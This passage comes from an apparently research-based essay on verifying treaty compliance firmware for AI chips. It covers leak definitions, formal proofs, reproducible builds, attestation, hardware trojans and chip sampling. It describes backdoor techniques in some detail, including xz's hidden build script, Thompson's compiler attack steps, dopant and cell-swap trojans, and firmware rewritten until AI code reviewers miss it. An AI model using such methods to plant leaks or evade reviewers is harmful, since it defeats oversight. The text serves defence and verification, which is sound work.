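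These contests are good evidence that a short program can mislead an expert. Craver's judges knew that every entry contained a trick, yet he said the 2008 tricks were difficult to work out. A treaty reviewer would face far more code without knowing whether it contained a trick. But the contests did not measure how often independent reviewers miss a planted fault, and entrants did not have to follow strict coding rules. Reviewers also learn to recognise common tricks. About a third of the 2015 entries relied on producing "not a number", the result of a calculation such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether this value is below a threshold comes out false. Craver generally kept these entries off his shortlist, partly because experienced C programmers are wary of unchecked division.

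An inspected state can avoid arguing over intent by agreeing with the verifier beforehand that any unapproved path from a secret to the report is grounds for rejecting the firmware. The verifier then has to fix any such path, whether it was an honest mistake or a planted leak.

### A backdoor outside the source files

The attacker who planted the 2024 backdoor in the compression program xz kept the malicious code out of the ordinary source files. Using the name Jia Tan, the attacker contributed to the project for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. They hid compiled code in files that looked like damaged or unusual samples for testing the compressor. An altered build script extracted the code and inserted it into the finished program. The critical lines of that script were in the packages released to users but not in the public source repository.

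A reviewer could have read every line of xz's C code without finding the backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft software engineer, discovered it after noticing that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual, and he might never have looked if the attacker's code had run faster.

The treaty reviewers would therefore need to examine everything that goes into the firmware, including build scripts, test data and generated files. They could also refuse any file that the build does not need. Rebuilding the firmware, as the inspectors at Mayak were to do, would show whether the verifier had added something after the review.

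### Defining a leak precisely

A reviewer who finds no leak may simply have missed one. A mathematical proof can do better, but it needs an exact definition of a leak. The usual starting point is *non-interference*, which requires that changing only the secrets never changes what an observer sees. Let *O*(*p*, *s*) be everything the verifier observes, including timing, when the public inputs are *p* and the secrets are *s*. Non-interference then means that for every *p* and any two possible secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂:

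*O*(*p*, *s*₁) = *O*(*p*, *s*₂)

An honest image redactor satisfies this condition if the hidden pixels count as the secrets, but a compliance check can't, because its verdict must depend on secret activity to be useful.

The two states can instead agree on a function *f* that gives the verdict, and demand identical observations only when the verdict is the same:

if *f*(*p*, *s*₁) = *f*(*p*, *s*₂), then *O*(*p*, *s*₁) = *O*(*p*, *s*₂)

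In the example above, *f* returns whether the job is on the list. Jobs 1 and 900 are both on it, so they must produce identical reports at identical times. The version with the early exit fails this condition, but the repaired version can satisfy it if the compiler and processor preserve its timing.

Such a proof doesn't show that the agreed function is harmless. If the verifier could change the list for each report, it could identify the current job in about ten reports by halving the possibilities each time, just as it could find a plutonium mass by adjusting a threshold. The inspected state has to consider what a long series of truthful answers would reveal, and hold constant any input the verifier could use to ask a more specific question.

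The definition also has to cover choices that the rules leave open. If the firmware may choose a report's release time or signature, it could follow every rule while letting a secret determine the choice. Lau (2026), in *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts*, warns that ordinary correctness proofs permit this because they show only that the specification allows each behaviour. Her method allows timing to depend only on public information or information that the specification explicitly releases.

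### Proofs that reach the circuit

The Orange Book accepted informal analysis of covert timing channels because, as Lau notes, it considered formal analysis beyond the technology of the time. MIT researchers have since produced machine-checked proofs that cover the software, hardware and timing of small devices together.

*Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) presented the Knox system and applied it to three *hardware security modules*, single-purpose devices that protect keys or perform other sensitive operations. Knox treated each device as one large problem, which made it too slow for public-key cryptography, which a signed compliance report requires. Its 2024 successor, Parfait, divides the problem into five levels, from a short specification down through source code and processor instructions to the circuit.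 A proof links each level to the next.

Parfait's method compares the real device with an imaginary emulator that contains none of the device's secrets. The emulator can only send commands to the specification and receive the permitted answers, and from those it must reproduce every signal on the device's output wires at every clock cycle. If the developers prove that no sequence of inputs can distinguish the two, the wires reveal nothing about the secrets beyond what the permitted answers reveal.

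A proof of this kind would also rule out hidden triggers that testers miss, because it covers every possible sequence of digital inputs. The proof would fail if a leak began only after a secret 64-bit challenge.

One of Parfait's examples is a device that signs messages with ECDSA. Its specification requires the device to calculate each nonce from a secret key and a counter. An inspected state can't confirm from the signature alone that firmware followed such a rule, but a proof that the device matches its specification can show this without revealing the signing key. The proof closes the nonce channel as long as the chip contains the proven design.

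The specification also gives the same empty answer for several kinds of error, so the device must not reveal which one occurred. To keep the timing identical, the software always calculates a signature and then blanks it out if a check has failed. Athalye and colleagues explain that their method would catch a programmer who returned different codes for different errors, or a compiler that introduced an early exit.

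Lau's 2026 thesis extends this work with Granite, a method for proving that a processor's timing depends only on events listed in an explicit contract, such as which memory addresses a program uses. She also combined a Granite proof with an automatic check of a compiled encryption program, so the result did not depend on trusting the compiler. While working on the proof, she found that the contract omitted a leak. A program's choice of where the processor jumps after an interruption could affect timing, and earlier proofs about software had not accounted for this.

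Her other method, MTIsolation, proves that programs sharing a chip behave as if they were on separate machines connected only by an agreed interface. Such a proof could show that compliance firmware has no access to the AI workload beyond the measurements it needs. Lau describes a shortcut that would fail the proof. Instead of erasing cached data each time a new program starts, a designer could label the data with a counter and ignore anything with an old label. When the counter ran out of numbers and started again, old data could appear current. Ordinary tests might never run long enough to reveal the problem.

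The table gives the size of some of these designs and the effort that the researchers reported.

| Design | What the proof allows out | Size | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfait signing device | Answers in a 40-line specification | 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 of hardware description | 80 hours of computer time |
| Parfait password device | Answers in a 30-line specification | 1,000 lines of software and 13,500 of hardware description | 2 hours of programming and 6 minutes of computer time |
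| MTIsolation two-core processor with caches | Communication through an agreed interface | 2,850 lines of hardware description | 17,750 lines of proof and about half an hour of computer time |

The two hours for the password device are a misleading guide to how much work such a proof takes, because Athalye and colleagues had already built the proof system and verified the hardware. They could not separate the labour on the signing device from the work of building the system. Lau reports that adding caches to her processor and proving them safe took three to four weeks.

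The verifier can write the proof as well as the firmware, because a computer checks each step and the check does not depend on the author's honesty. For Parfait's signing device, the inspected state would need to study the 40-line specification and about 100 lines describing how to communicate with the device, instead of nearly 16,000 lines of software and hardware description. It would also have to trust the proof-checking tools, so it should obtain them independently of the verifier.

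These proofs cover only digital signals. Both projects exclude physical leaks, such as changes in power use or radio emissions, and neither shows that a factory built the chip as designed. An inspected country can control who gets close enough to measure these leaks, but this doesn't verify that the finished chip matches its design.

### The size of a real AI chip

Firmware for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most widely used for AI, is far larger than anything in the table. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs contain a separate processor that manages the chip, and its firmware file is tens of megabytes. A 2,300-line program usually compiles to tens of kilobytes, so Nvidia's file is roughly a thousand times larger, although some of it is data rather than code.

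The hardware is also more complicated. Parfait's processors carry out instructions in order, and Athalye and colleagues say that faster processors, which rearrange instructions as they run, would need new techniques. Lau's Granite proof uses a four-stage processor and a simplified model of memory. A GPU runs thousands of operations at once, and they compete for the same memory and connections. This can affect timing in ways that examining each part alone would not reveal.

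The two states could use these methods without proving the whole GPU safe, by putting the signing key and the report-writing code in a small, separate processor and proving what that processor can send. Speed would not be a serious obstacle, because each chip in the treaty cluster needs only one signature an hour. Parfait's signing device makes about one a second, roughly a twelfth of the rate of comparable commercial devices.

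The small processor would still depend on the GPU for its measurements. If the GPU's firmware hides a message in its choice of status codes, the small processor will still sign those codes correctly. The proof therefore protects the inspected state only if the measurements come from a component that can also be verified, or if strict limits leave the GPU's firmware few choices. Baker and colleagues list developing open-source, highly vetted hardware for on-chip security as an unfinished research task, and getting leading chipmakers to adopt it as a separate, later task.

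### AI models as reviewers

AI models can read far more code than a team of people, so they could help review the large part of GPU firmware that nobody can yet prove safe. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated system on one module of NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. The module receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the accelerator. The system found that the module did not check whether a sender had permission to make a request, and it wrote tests to confirm this. In simulation, 30 of 31 requests reached other parts of the accelerator unchecked, and the other went to an unused address.

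This work was useful, but the missing check was not a planted backdoor and might be harmless if another part of the chip blocks unauthorised senders. A study of one module also can't show how often such a system would miss a hidden leak or wrongly flag harmless code. Hasan and colleagues warn that engineers should confirm AI findings through simulation and formal reasoning.

For an inspected state, missing a leak is much worse than investigating a false alarm. If firmware had 2,000 functions, one of which contained a planted leak, an AI reviewer that detected half of all such leaks and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean functions would raise about 100 false alarms. At half a day each, investigating them would take an engineer 50 working days. The state could easily manage that, but it would still have only an even chance of finding the leak. It should therefore set the reviewer to report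 anything doubtful, and never treat a clean result as certification.

Running the same model many times would help only if it missed different things each time. The verifier may be able to make every run miss the same planted leak, because it can test its firmware on the same commercial models and rewrite the leak until none of them detects it. A detection rate measured on backdoors not adapted to the detector would then be too optimistic. The inspected state could respond by using a private model trained on examples the verifier has never seen. It would also have reason to avoid a model from the verifier's own companies, since that model might have learned to overlook certain code.

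An honest verifier could use the same tools to find accidental leaks before submitting its firmware, which would avoid rejected versions and accusations of bad faith. Both sides might gain even more from using AI to write proofs, because a sound proof checker will reject a faulty proof, whereas an AI model that overlooks a backdoor when reviewing code gives false reassurance. People would still have to read the short specification and decide whether it describes what they agreed to disclose.

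## Showing that the chip runs the reviewed code

Reviews and proofs cover human-readable source code, but a chip runs a *binary*, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from that code. The inspected state therefore has to follow the approved code through several more steps before it can rely on the review. It can check each step, but every check still requires it to take something on trust.

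| Step | Check | Who can do it | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source to binary | Compile separately and compare | Both states | The source and the compiler |
| The compiler itself | Rebuild it with an unrelated compiler | Either state | The compiler's source and the second compiler |
| Binary to running chip | The chip signs a record of what it loaded | Anyone who trusts the chip's key | The chip's first code, its key, and code outside the record |
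| Design to silicon | Destroy sample chips and image them | A laboratory with the design files | Every chip that goes into service |

### Compiling the firmware twice

Two engineers who compile the same source often get different binaries. Many build tools write the date and time into the binary. Compilers may record the name of the folder that held the source, which differs between computers. A build script may also process the source files in whatever order the operating system lists them, so the routines end up in different places in the binary.

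These differences rarely affect what a program does, but they prevent a simple comparison. In a *reproducible build*, the two states remove them by fixing the date, using the same folder name, sorting the files and agreeing on the exact version of every tool. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a study of protected areas inside processors, describes a build that identifies every input, including system libraries and build scripts, by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Full reproducibility is still not normal practice, and Gloria Z expects AI software to be especially hard to build this way because much of it is complex and secret.

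Each state then compiles the firmware on its own computers and hashes the resulting binary. With a good 256-bit hash function, nobody can feasibly construct two different binaries with the same hash, so if the hashes match, the files are identical. The comparison must exclude signatures on the finished file, since only the holder of the signing key can produce them. The inspected state compares the file it received with the one it compiled, so it does not have to trust what the verifier says about the build.

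It should also insist on an exact match, even if the developer explains, perhaps honestly, that the last few differing bytes are only a random build number. The public key that a kleptographic leak needs can fit in 256 unexplained bits, and a trigger can fit in 64.

When builds of the same code don't match, a common alternative is a trusted builder, such as GitHub Actions, which compiles the program and signs a statement of what it did. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, a US company, so a rival of the United States would have little reason to accept that statement.

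A matching build shows that the binary came from the source, but the source may still contain a backdoor. Two states that built xz from its 2024 release packages could have obtained identical binaries that both contained the backdoor, because the script that inserted it was one of the inputs they had agreed on.

### A backdoor that survives recompiling

The comparison also fails if both states use the same malicious compiler. Karger and Schell described this danger in a study of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force, and Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made it famous in a lecture in 1984. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) recounts how Thompson's attack worked:

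1. Thompson added code to the source of the Unix C compiler. Whenever the compiler processed the system's login program, this code inserted a backdoor that let him in.
2. He added a second piece of code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both additions into it.
3. He compiled the altered source, which gave him a malicious compiler binary.
4. He removed both additions from the source.

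Anyone who compiled the compiler's clean source with Thompson's malicious binary got another malicious binary. Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed. He had also subverted the disassembler, the tool that would have shown the group the compiler's actual instructions.

A verifier could use the same method against treaty firmware. It wrote the firmware, so it would know exactly which source the compiler had to recognise.

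Wheeler's remedy, *diverse double-compiling*, tests a suspect compiler with the help of a second one. Call the suspect binary *A*, its published source *s*, and the second compiler *T*:

1. Compile *s* with *A*. The result should be identical to *A*, which shows that the build is repeatable. A malicious compiler can pass this test, because it reproduces itself.
2. Compile *s* with *T* to get a new compiler, *B*₁.
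3. Compile *s* with *B*₁ to get *B*₂.
4. Compare *B*₂ with *A*, bit for bit.

*B*₁ and *A* contain different instructions because different compilers produced them. But both came from the same source, so if *A* is a faithful translation of it, they must produce the same output from the same input. *B*₂ will then match *A* exactly. If *A* contains a hidden backdoor that *T* does not add, *B*₂ will lack it and the comparison will fail.

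The method assumes that *T* compiles *s* correctly and doesn't insert the same backdoor. *T* can be very slow, or even malicious, as long as the malice doesn't affect this result. A treaty makes this assumption fairly easy to satisfy, because each state can supply its own second compiler. The verifier doesn't need to trust the inspected state's choice, only to accept that *A* is the compiler both will use. An old compiler is also useful, because its authors could hardly have written a trigger for source code that didn't yet exist.

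Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), proves formally that the method works under its stated assumptions and demonstrates it on four compilers, including a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor and GCC, a large compiler in wide industrial use. With GCC, several attempts that should have worked failed, and Wheeler and a colleague had to find out why. A mismatch therefore calls for an investigation, but it can come from an ordinary defect or an unrepeatable build rather than a backdoor.

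Like the comparison of firmware builds, the check only shows that a program matches its source. Somebody still has to read the compiler's source, and a compiler like GCC has millions of lines. The states could choose a much smaller compiler for the small program that signs reports. They would also have to test the tools around it, because Wheeler warns that an attacker can put a trigger in an assembler, a library or the operating system.

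### What the chip loads when it starts

A processor starts by running a small program in read-only memory (ROM), which the factory builds into the circuit. That program loads the first piece of firmware, which loads the next, until the operating system and its applications are running. Under *secure boot*, each stage checks the next stage's digital signature and refuses to start it unless the signature is valid.

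*Measurement* keeps a record of what actually loaded. Before starting the next stage, the chip hashes it and combines the result with the existing record:

new record = H(old record, H(next stage))

Nobody can reverse the hash function H, so code that loads later cannot remove an earlier entry. A malicious stage can record false hashes for the stages after it, but its own hash is already in the record.

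In *attestation*, the chip uses a private key to sign this record together with a challenge from the requester. The inspected state could calculate the expected record from its own builds and compare it with the signed records from all 64 chips in the treaty cluster. It could also remove the memory chip that stores the firmware and read it with its own equipment. This second check requires either unencrypted firmware or the decryption key. It also works only if the memory chip returns the same data to that equipment as to the processor, so it would be safer for the inspected state to supply the memory chips itself.

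Nothing checks the ROM, so a malicious ROM could load altered firmware and record the hash of the approved version, and every later stage would look correct. A command that prints out the ROM proves little, because the chip could keep a clean copy to print instead. Nobody can repair the ROM after manufacture. The review should therefore include the ROM's source, and a laboratory has to compare that source with the circuit in real chips.

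The record can also omit something important. Gloria Z thinks this may be the most likely way for such systems to fail, and cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service by the security company Trail of Bits. The auditors stressed that the record has to include settings and start-up options because they can change what a program does. In treaty firmware, an unrecorded setting that switched on detailed diagnostics could open a covert channel without changing the approved binary. Attestation also describes the chip at start-up, so an attacker could later exploit a flaw in the running program to alter it without changing the record.

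The signature depends on a key that the manufacturer usually puts into the chip and certifies. Anyone who has such a key, or can certify a new one, can sign a record for any code without having the chip. If the manufacturer is in the verifier's country, the inspected state would be relying on its rival's industry to confirm that the rival's firmware is clean. The verifier's risk is that the inspected state, which holds the chips, could extract their keys. Gloria Z thinks a state could do this fairly easily by tapping the connections between components. *Physically unclonable functions*, which derive a key from tiny accidental differences between chips, could remove the need for a manufacturer to insert one, but both states would still have to trust the circuit that reads those differences.

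### Who can change the firmware later

Secure boot accepts any firmware signed with the right key. A verifier that holds this key alone can replace the certified firmware the day after the review ends, and the new version will pass every signature check. An inspected state that holds it alone can install firmware that sends false reports. The chips should therefore require both states' signatures, and each state should sign only a binary that it has reproduced. This rule and both public keys need to be in the ROM, because an update could change them if they were stored anywhere else.

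An AI chip already in service typically checks only its manufacturer's signature, and nobody can add a second key to its ROM. As a cruder defence, the inspected state can block updates to these chips, because the updates have to arrive through its own network.

Security patches complicate this arrangement. Gloria Z argues that once a manufacturer has patched a flaw, everyone should immediately treat machines on the old version as insecure. A verifier that followed this rule would stop trusting reports from unpatched chips, and the inspected state would have to choose between running code it had barely reviewed and appearing to cheat. A hostile verifier could even force this choice by keeping a known flaw secret until revealing it suited its plans. To reduce the pressure, the treaty could set a review period in which reports from the old version still count, perhaps with extra inspections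 in the meantime. Reproducible builds also help, because reviewers can confirm that the new binary differs from the old one only where the source does.

Signatures on old versions also remain valid. If version 3 fixed a timing leak, version 2 still has both states' signatures, and a chip that checked only signatures would run it. Engineers prevent this *rollback* with tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore. The fuses record the oldest version the chip may accept.

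The verifier benefits most from this protection, because the inspected state controls the machines and might want to reinstall a version whose reports it knew how to fake. But many devices keep a backup copy of their firmware and start it if the main copy fails. If the backup is an old version with a leak, firmware that crashes on purpose can make the device run it, so the fuse rule has to apply to backups as well. The disadvantage for the inspected state is that if the new version leaks, the chip can't return to the previous one, and the reports have to stop until both states approve a third.

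### Processors that nobody reviewed

A server contains many processors besides the one that signs reports. Network cards, storage drives, power controllers and the management controller that lets engineers restart the machine remotely all have their own firmware. Some of these components can read the server's memory or delay its messages. Baker and colleagues extend their warnings about AI chips to the other high-performance chips in a cluster, especially the central processors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also identifies risks inside the AI chip's package, where separate pieces of silicon for computing and memory exchange data across a shared base. A malicious piece of silicon in the package could send false measurements to uncompromised firmware.

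Attesting one program doesn't show what else is running. In Gloria Z's example, a server runs one isolated program that attests accurately and another that the verifier hasn't been told about. If a data centre with 10,000 AI chips diverted 1 per cent of its capacity in this way, it could reach a treaty limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. The inspected state faces the same problem, because code that leaks information could run on a processor that the signed record doesn't cover.

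Baker and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to using one chip both to run AI workloads and to check them. Nvidia's GPUs have no dedicated security module, only their general management processor. Better security might require changing the whole AI chip, which would delay a lucrative product. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip checks to have unfixable flaws without a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips. They suggest separate verification hardware to avoid this trade-off.

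Open designs would make such hardware easier to review. OpenTitan is an open-source security chip, and Caliptra is an open-source security block that manufacturers can build into larger chips. Anyone can read their circuit descriptions and ROM code. Each can act as a *root of trust*, the component that starts first and verifies the others. By June 2026, according to Gloria Z, several such projects were well established, and some of their designs were in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Manufacturing and supply chains remained opaque. An inspected state could read every line of Caliptra and still not know whether a factory had built the published version, or whether the surrounding chip could bypass it.

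### Silicon that betrays honest firmware

A *hardware trojan* is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Firmware depends on those circuits for everything it does. A trojan can supply a predictable number when the firmware requests a random one, or let a program read part of the memory that the firmware has blocked.

A chip can be sabotaged without adding wires or transistors. Chipmakers control how regions of silicon conduct by adding traces of other elements, called dopants. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), an early demonstration first presented in 2013, showed that using the wrong type of dopant in a few transistors could fix a circuit's output at a constant value. The wiring layers stayed the same, so the usual microscope images would match the design.

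Becker and colleagues applied this to a random-number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator produces each 128-bit number by encrypting a counter. A trojan can fix the encryption key and all but, say, 32 bits of the counter. The output still looks random and passes both the chip's self-test and a standard set of statistical tests, but anyone who knows the constants has only 2³² (about four billion) possibilities to try. If the inspected state used such a generator to create its encryption keys, the verifier could find those keys by trial and error on recorded traffic, without needing to hide any data in compliance reports.

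Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, found another kind of change that microscope images can miss. Designers assemble chips from a library of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple logical function. Under an electron microscope, the vertical connections in a cell appear as a pattern of bright dots. Dorschel and colleagues compared these patterns in four chips from successive manufacturing generations, scoring each pair of cells from 0 (no matching dots) to 1 (a perfect match). In the three older generations (90, 65 and 40 nanometres), cells with different functions scored about 0.35 to 0.37 on average. At 28 nanometres, the average was 0.5, and five pairs were indistinguishable. Most of the closest matches were between cells with opposite functions, such as one that inverts a signal and one that passes it on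 unchanged.

They then designed a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor that OpenTitan also uses. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read protected memory. They tested the designs in simulation and did not manufacture them. A tester who tried a forbidden operation would discover this backdoor, because the operation would succeed. A backdoor with a secret trigger would be harder to detect but would require many more swaps.

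Designers can defend against such swaps by avoiding lookalike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues banned the nine cell types in the five indistinguishable pairs, the area, delay and power use of the 28-nanometre design each rose by less than 0.05 per cent. A factory could still insert a banned cell, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. This defence assumes an honest design and an attacker who can only exchange standard cells. Dorschel and colleagues accept that nobody has a practical defence against an attacker with complete control of the factory. They expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink, which would make the problem worse for AI chips, whose features are far smaller than those in the 28-nanometre design.

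### Looking for trojans without destroying the chip

Many detection methods compare a suspect chip with one known to be clean, or require full access to its design. *COVERT* (2026) points out that the buyer of an off-the-shelf processor has neither. In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) instead recorded the electromagnetic signals from a single chip and used software to sort the recordings into groups. They tested the method on a reprogrammable chip that performed encryption and to which they had added four trojans. One trojan leaked the encryption key after it received a particular sequence of inputs, and its signals then formed a clearly separate group.

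One of the 1,000 test inputs triggered that trojan, which stayed active for the rest of the run, so about half of the recordings captured its activity. The method treats very small groups as noise and classifies a chip as "not suspicious" if less than 20 per cent of the activity looks abnormal. A trojan that activated only on a particular 64-bit challenge, or affected one report in a million, would pass.

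Imaging doesn't depend on a trigger, but it usually destroys the chip. Laboratories grind or etch away material to expose the layers they want to see, so the chips they examine this way can't go into service. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that laboratories therefore tend to examine small samples, high-risk batches and parts that already look suspicious.

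A clean image of one chip is weak evidence about another unless both were made the same way. Chips printed from the same masks, the templates for a circuit's layout, should share that layout. But a factory can use a second set of masks, treat one batch with different dopants, or add something when it packages an individual chip. Somebody could also swap a few chips during shipping, and checking serial numbers would not reveal any of these changes.

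*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes auditing the final design and imaging a statistical sample of the finished chips. It mainly aims to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and the sample has a good chance of finding a change that widespread. But a leak may need only one bad chip, since a single chip can send out an encryption key.

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (April 2026), Ilhan, Withers and colleagues evaluated countermeasures from chip design to manufacture and concluded that no single technique gives sufficient protection. They recommend combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips that would do the most damage if compromised. They also suggest that neutral authorities could run checks that rival states would not trust each other to do.

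The small, separate processor that signs the reports would be a good candidate for the strictest checks. It can be slow, so the two states could use an older manufacturing process whose larger features are easier to image. They could ban lookalike cells, have a factory in a neutral country make far more chips than they need, and destroy a large share of them to inspect them. The AI chip holds the model weights, but it is too complex and expensive to check this way.

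## Writing the firmware jointly and sampling the copies

An inspected state that reviews finished firmware has to find whatever its rival may have hidden there. If its engineers help write the firmware, they can question a suspicious choice as soon as someone proposes it. Nuclear scientists have tried this kind of joint work on real equipment. They have also devised a way of choosing between copies that lets each side examine the equipment without letting the other change it afterwards.

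### Three ways to divide the work

MacArthur and colleagues compare three arrangements for developing treaty equipment. Inspectors can build and authenticate it, then let the host certify it, as in most inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The host can build and certify it, and the inspectors then get an often very limited chance to authenticate it. The two sides can also develop it together. For compliance firmware, each arrangement would leave a different fear unresolved.

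| Who builds it | What the inspected state fears | What the verifier fears |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | A planted leak that its review misses | Changes after delivery |
| Inspected state | Its own mistakes | Firmware that always reports "compliant" |
| Both | A flaw hidden in the verifier's contribution | A flaw hidden in the inspected state's contribution |

Joint design is easier than this conflict suggests, because the two sides want similar equipment. MacArthur and colleagues list 14 design principles, such as simplicity, few functions and complete documentation, and 10 of them serve both sides. Either side can veto the design. Most treaties are also reciprocal, so a host that abuses its position can expect the same treatment when it becomes the inspector.

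But they assume that both sides are committed to the agreement. An inspected state can take less comfort from that assumption than a nuclear inspector can, because a verifier could sincerely want the treaty to succeed and still use its firmware to spy.

### Who examines the equipment last

A joint design doesn't settle who gets the last private look at the device. If the inspectors have it last, the host will worry that they added a leak. If the host then checks it again, the inspectors will worry that it added a way to cheat. MacArthur and colleagues avoid this endless exchange by making several copies:

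1. Both sides develop the equipment together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The host privately certifies several more copies.
3. The inspectors pick one of these at random for use and at least one other to take home. The rest go into storage under both sides' seals as spares.
4. The inspectors examine the copy they took home, using any test they like.
5. Both sides test the copy chosen for use at the host's site.
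6. They use it for the inspection.

The host is the last to have private access to the copy in use, so it knows that the inspectors haven't altered it. The inspectors never examine that copy in private, but they do examine another, and the host couldn't have predicted which one they would choose. If the host had altered every copy, the inspectors would have a good chance of finding out.

For the procedure to work, the host has to guard the copies between certification and use, and the inspectors have to watch the copy that will be used from the moment they choose it. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that nobody understands its practical difficulties well.

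### Reversing the roles for chips

When the verifier supplies the chips, the inspected state should make the random choice. Suppose the 64-chip treaty cluster needs 64 small processors to sign its reports, one for each AI chip. The verifier has 100 made to an agreed design and checks them privately before delivery. The inspected state then draws lots to choose 20 for its own laboratory, 64 for the cluster and 16 to store under both states' seals. The laboratory takes its 20 apart and compares them with the design. Meanwhile, both states check the firmware on the remaining 80, test them together and install the 64 under joint seal.

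Each processor should generate its signing key only after the draw, so that the laboratory never handles a key that the verifier will accept. The inspected state could still use the 20 specimens to practise extracting keys or defeating the tamper protection.

### How many chips to destroy

Suppose the verifier has altered ten of the 100 processors, and the laboratory recognises any altered one it examines. The first altered processor escapes if it is among the 80 that survive, which has a probability of 80/100. If it does, the second has 79 chances in 99, and so on. The probability that all ten escape is:

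80/100 × 79/99 × … × 71/91 ≈ 0.095

The inspected state therefore has a better than 90 per cent chance of discovering the sabotage. That chance is much lower if the verifier alters fewer processors. The table's last column excludes cases in which every altered processor ends up among the spares.

| Altered processors in 100 | Chance that all escape | Chance that all escape and at least one enters service |
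|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 64% |
| 2 | 64% | 61% |
| 5 | 32% | 32% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

A verifier that needs only one bad processor to leak a key is least likely to be caught if it alters only one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest extensively testing one in every 1,000 finished devices. This would give a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a single altered device. They acknowledge that one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model.

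The inspected state can improve its odds by ordering far more processors than it needs. If it orders 640, picks 64 at random and destroys the rest, a single altered processor has a 10 per cent chance of entering service. If the verifier alters two, both must be among the 64 to escape, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening.

AI chips are too expensive to destroy in such proportions, so the inspected state could instead try to stop the verifier from knowing which chips the state will receive. Aarne and Petrie recommend giving each customer as random a collection of devices as possible. To expect one altered chip in a random purchase of 64, the verifier would have to alter about one in 64 of all the chips on sale. By destroying 200 chips from the same supply, the state would then have a 96 per cent chance of finding an altered one. This requires that the supplier not know who the buyer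 is, which is hard to arrange when governments license exports.

The two states don't need to sample firmware, because they can compare the hash of every chip's copy with the hash of their own builds. In *Joint Development*, MacArthur (2011) asked whether proving that two copies remain equal could replace examining the one in use. For firmware it largely can, but in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues know of no way to prove that two advanced chips are identical.

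### The American-Russian plutonium detector

The most ambitious attempt at joint development grew out of the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA studied how the agency could verify material from nuclear weapons. The Initiative ran from 1996 to 2002 and ended without a treaty in force, but the participants wrote a model agreement that Rockwood and Shea, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think future negotiators could still use. The participants also agreed that a plutonium detector should check whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded a threshold, according to *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* (2010).

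All three parties contributed to the initial design of this detector, AVNG (attribute verification with neutrons and gamma rays). Smith and MacArthur (2019) report in *AVNG* that the United States then paid for it and that VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, built it.

AVNG had a secure mode, which showed only red and green lights, and an open mode, which displayed the full measurements of unclassified test material. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) explains how the designers hid the mode from the measuring software, a precaution that Geelhood and colleagues had also wanted at Mayak. One computer controlled the mode and another made the measurements. Data could travel only from the second to the first, so the measuring computer did the same calculations in either mode. The measuring software could still have recognised a particular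 kind of plutonium from its radiation.

The Russians demonstrated the device over three days in June 2009. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010), describes how the American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area, followed the measurements by telephone and watched a video of them each afternoon. To confirm that the video was genuine, the observers asked the operators to smile and wave at particular moments, and handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, to appear in that day's recording.

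Grooves in the canisters signaled to the control computer that the contents were unclassified. On the third day, the operators measured a kilogram of plutonium in the open mode, filled in the groove and measured the plutonium again in the secure mode. They also opened a door during a secure measurement, cut the power, pressed the emergency stop and tried to calibrate the detector with an empty container. Kondratov and colleagues report that every measurement produced the correct lights and that the system shut down safely when something went wrong.

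The demonstration was weaker evidence for the Americans than for the Russians, because a baggage tag can show when someone made a video but not what code the computers were running. MacArthur concluded that joint development helps people answer "Could it work?" but doesn't directly answer "Is it working?", and he warned that it could create a false sense of security. In their later paper, MacArthur and colleagues said that work on AVNG had explored some problems of joint development but wasn't a true example of it.

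The teams found it much easier to share a design than to build the device together. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, reports that experts met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly calls, but should have communicated more. The project took far too long, partly because of budgets and politics, and staff turnover delayed it further. He still concluded that adversaries can design a measuring system together, though only with a great deal of work. The narrow task helped, as did an earlier agreement to hide the detailed measurements, because the Russians then did not have to explain which ones were sensitive or why.

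### Britain, Norway and a processor from 1975

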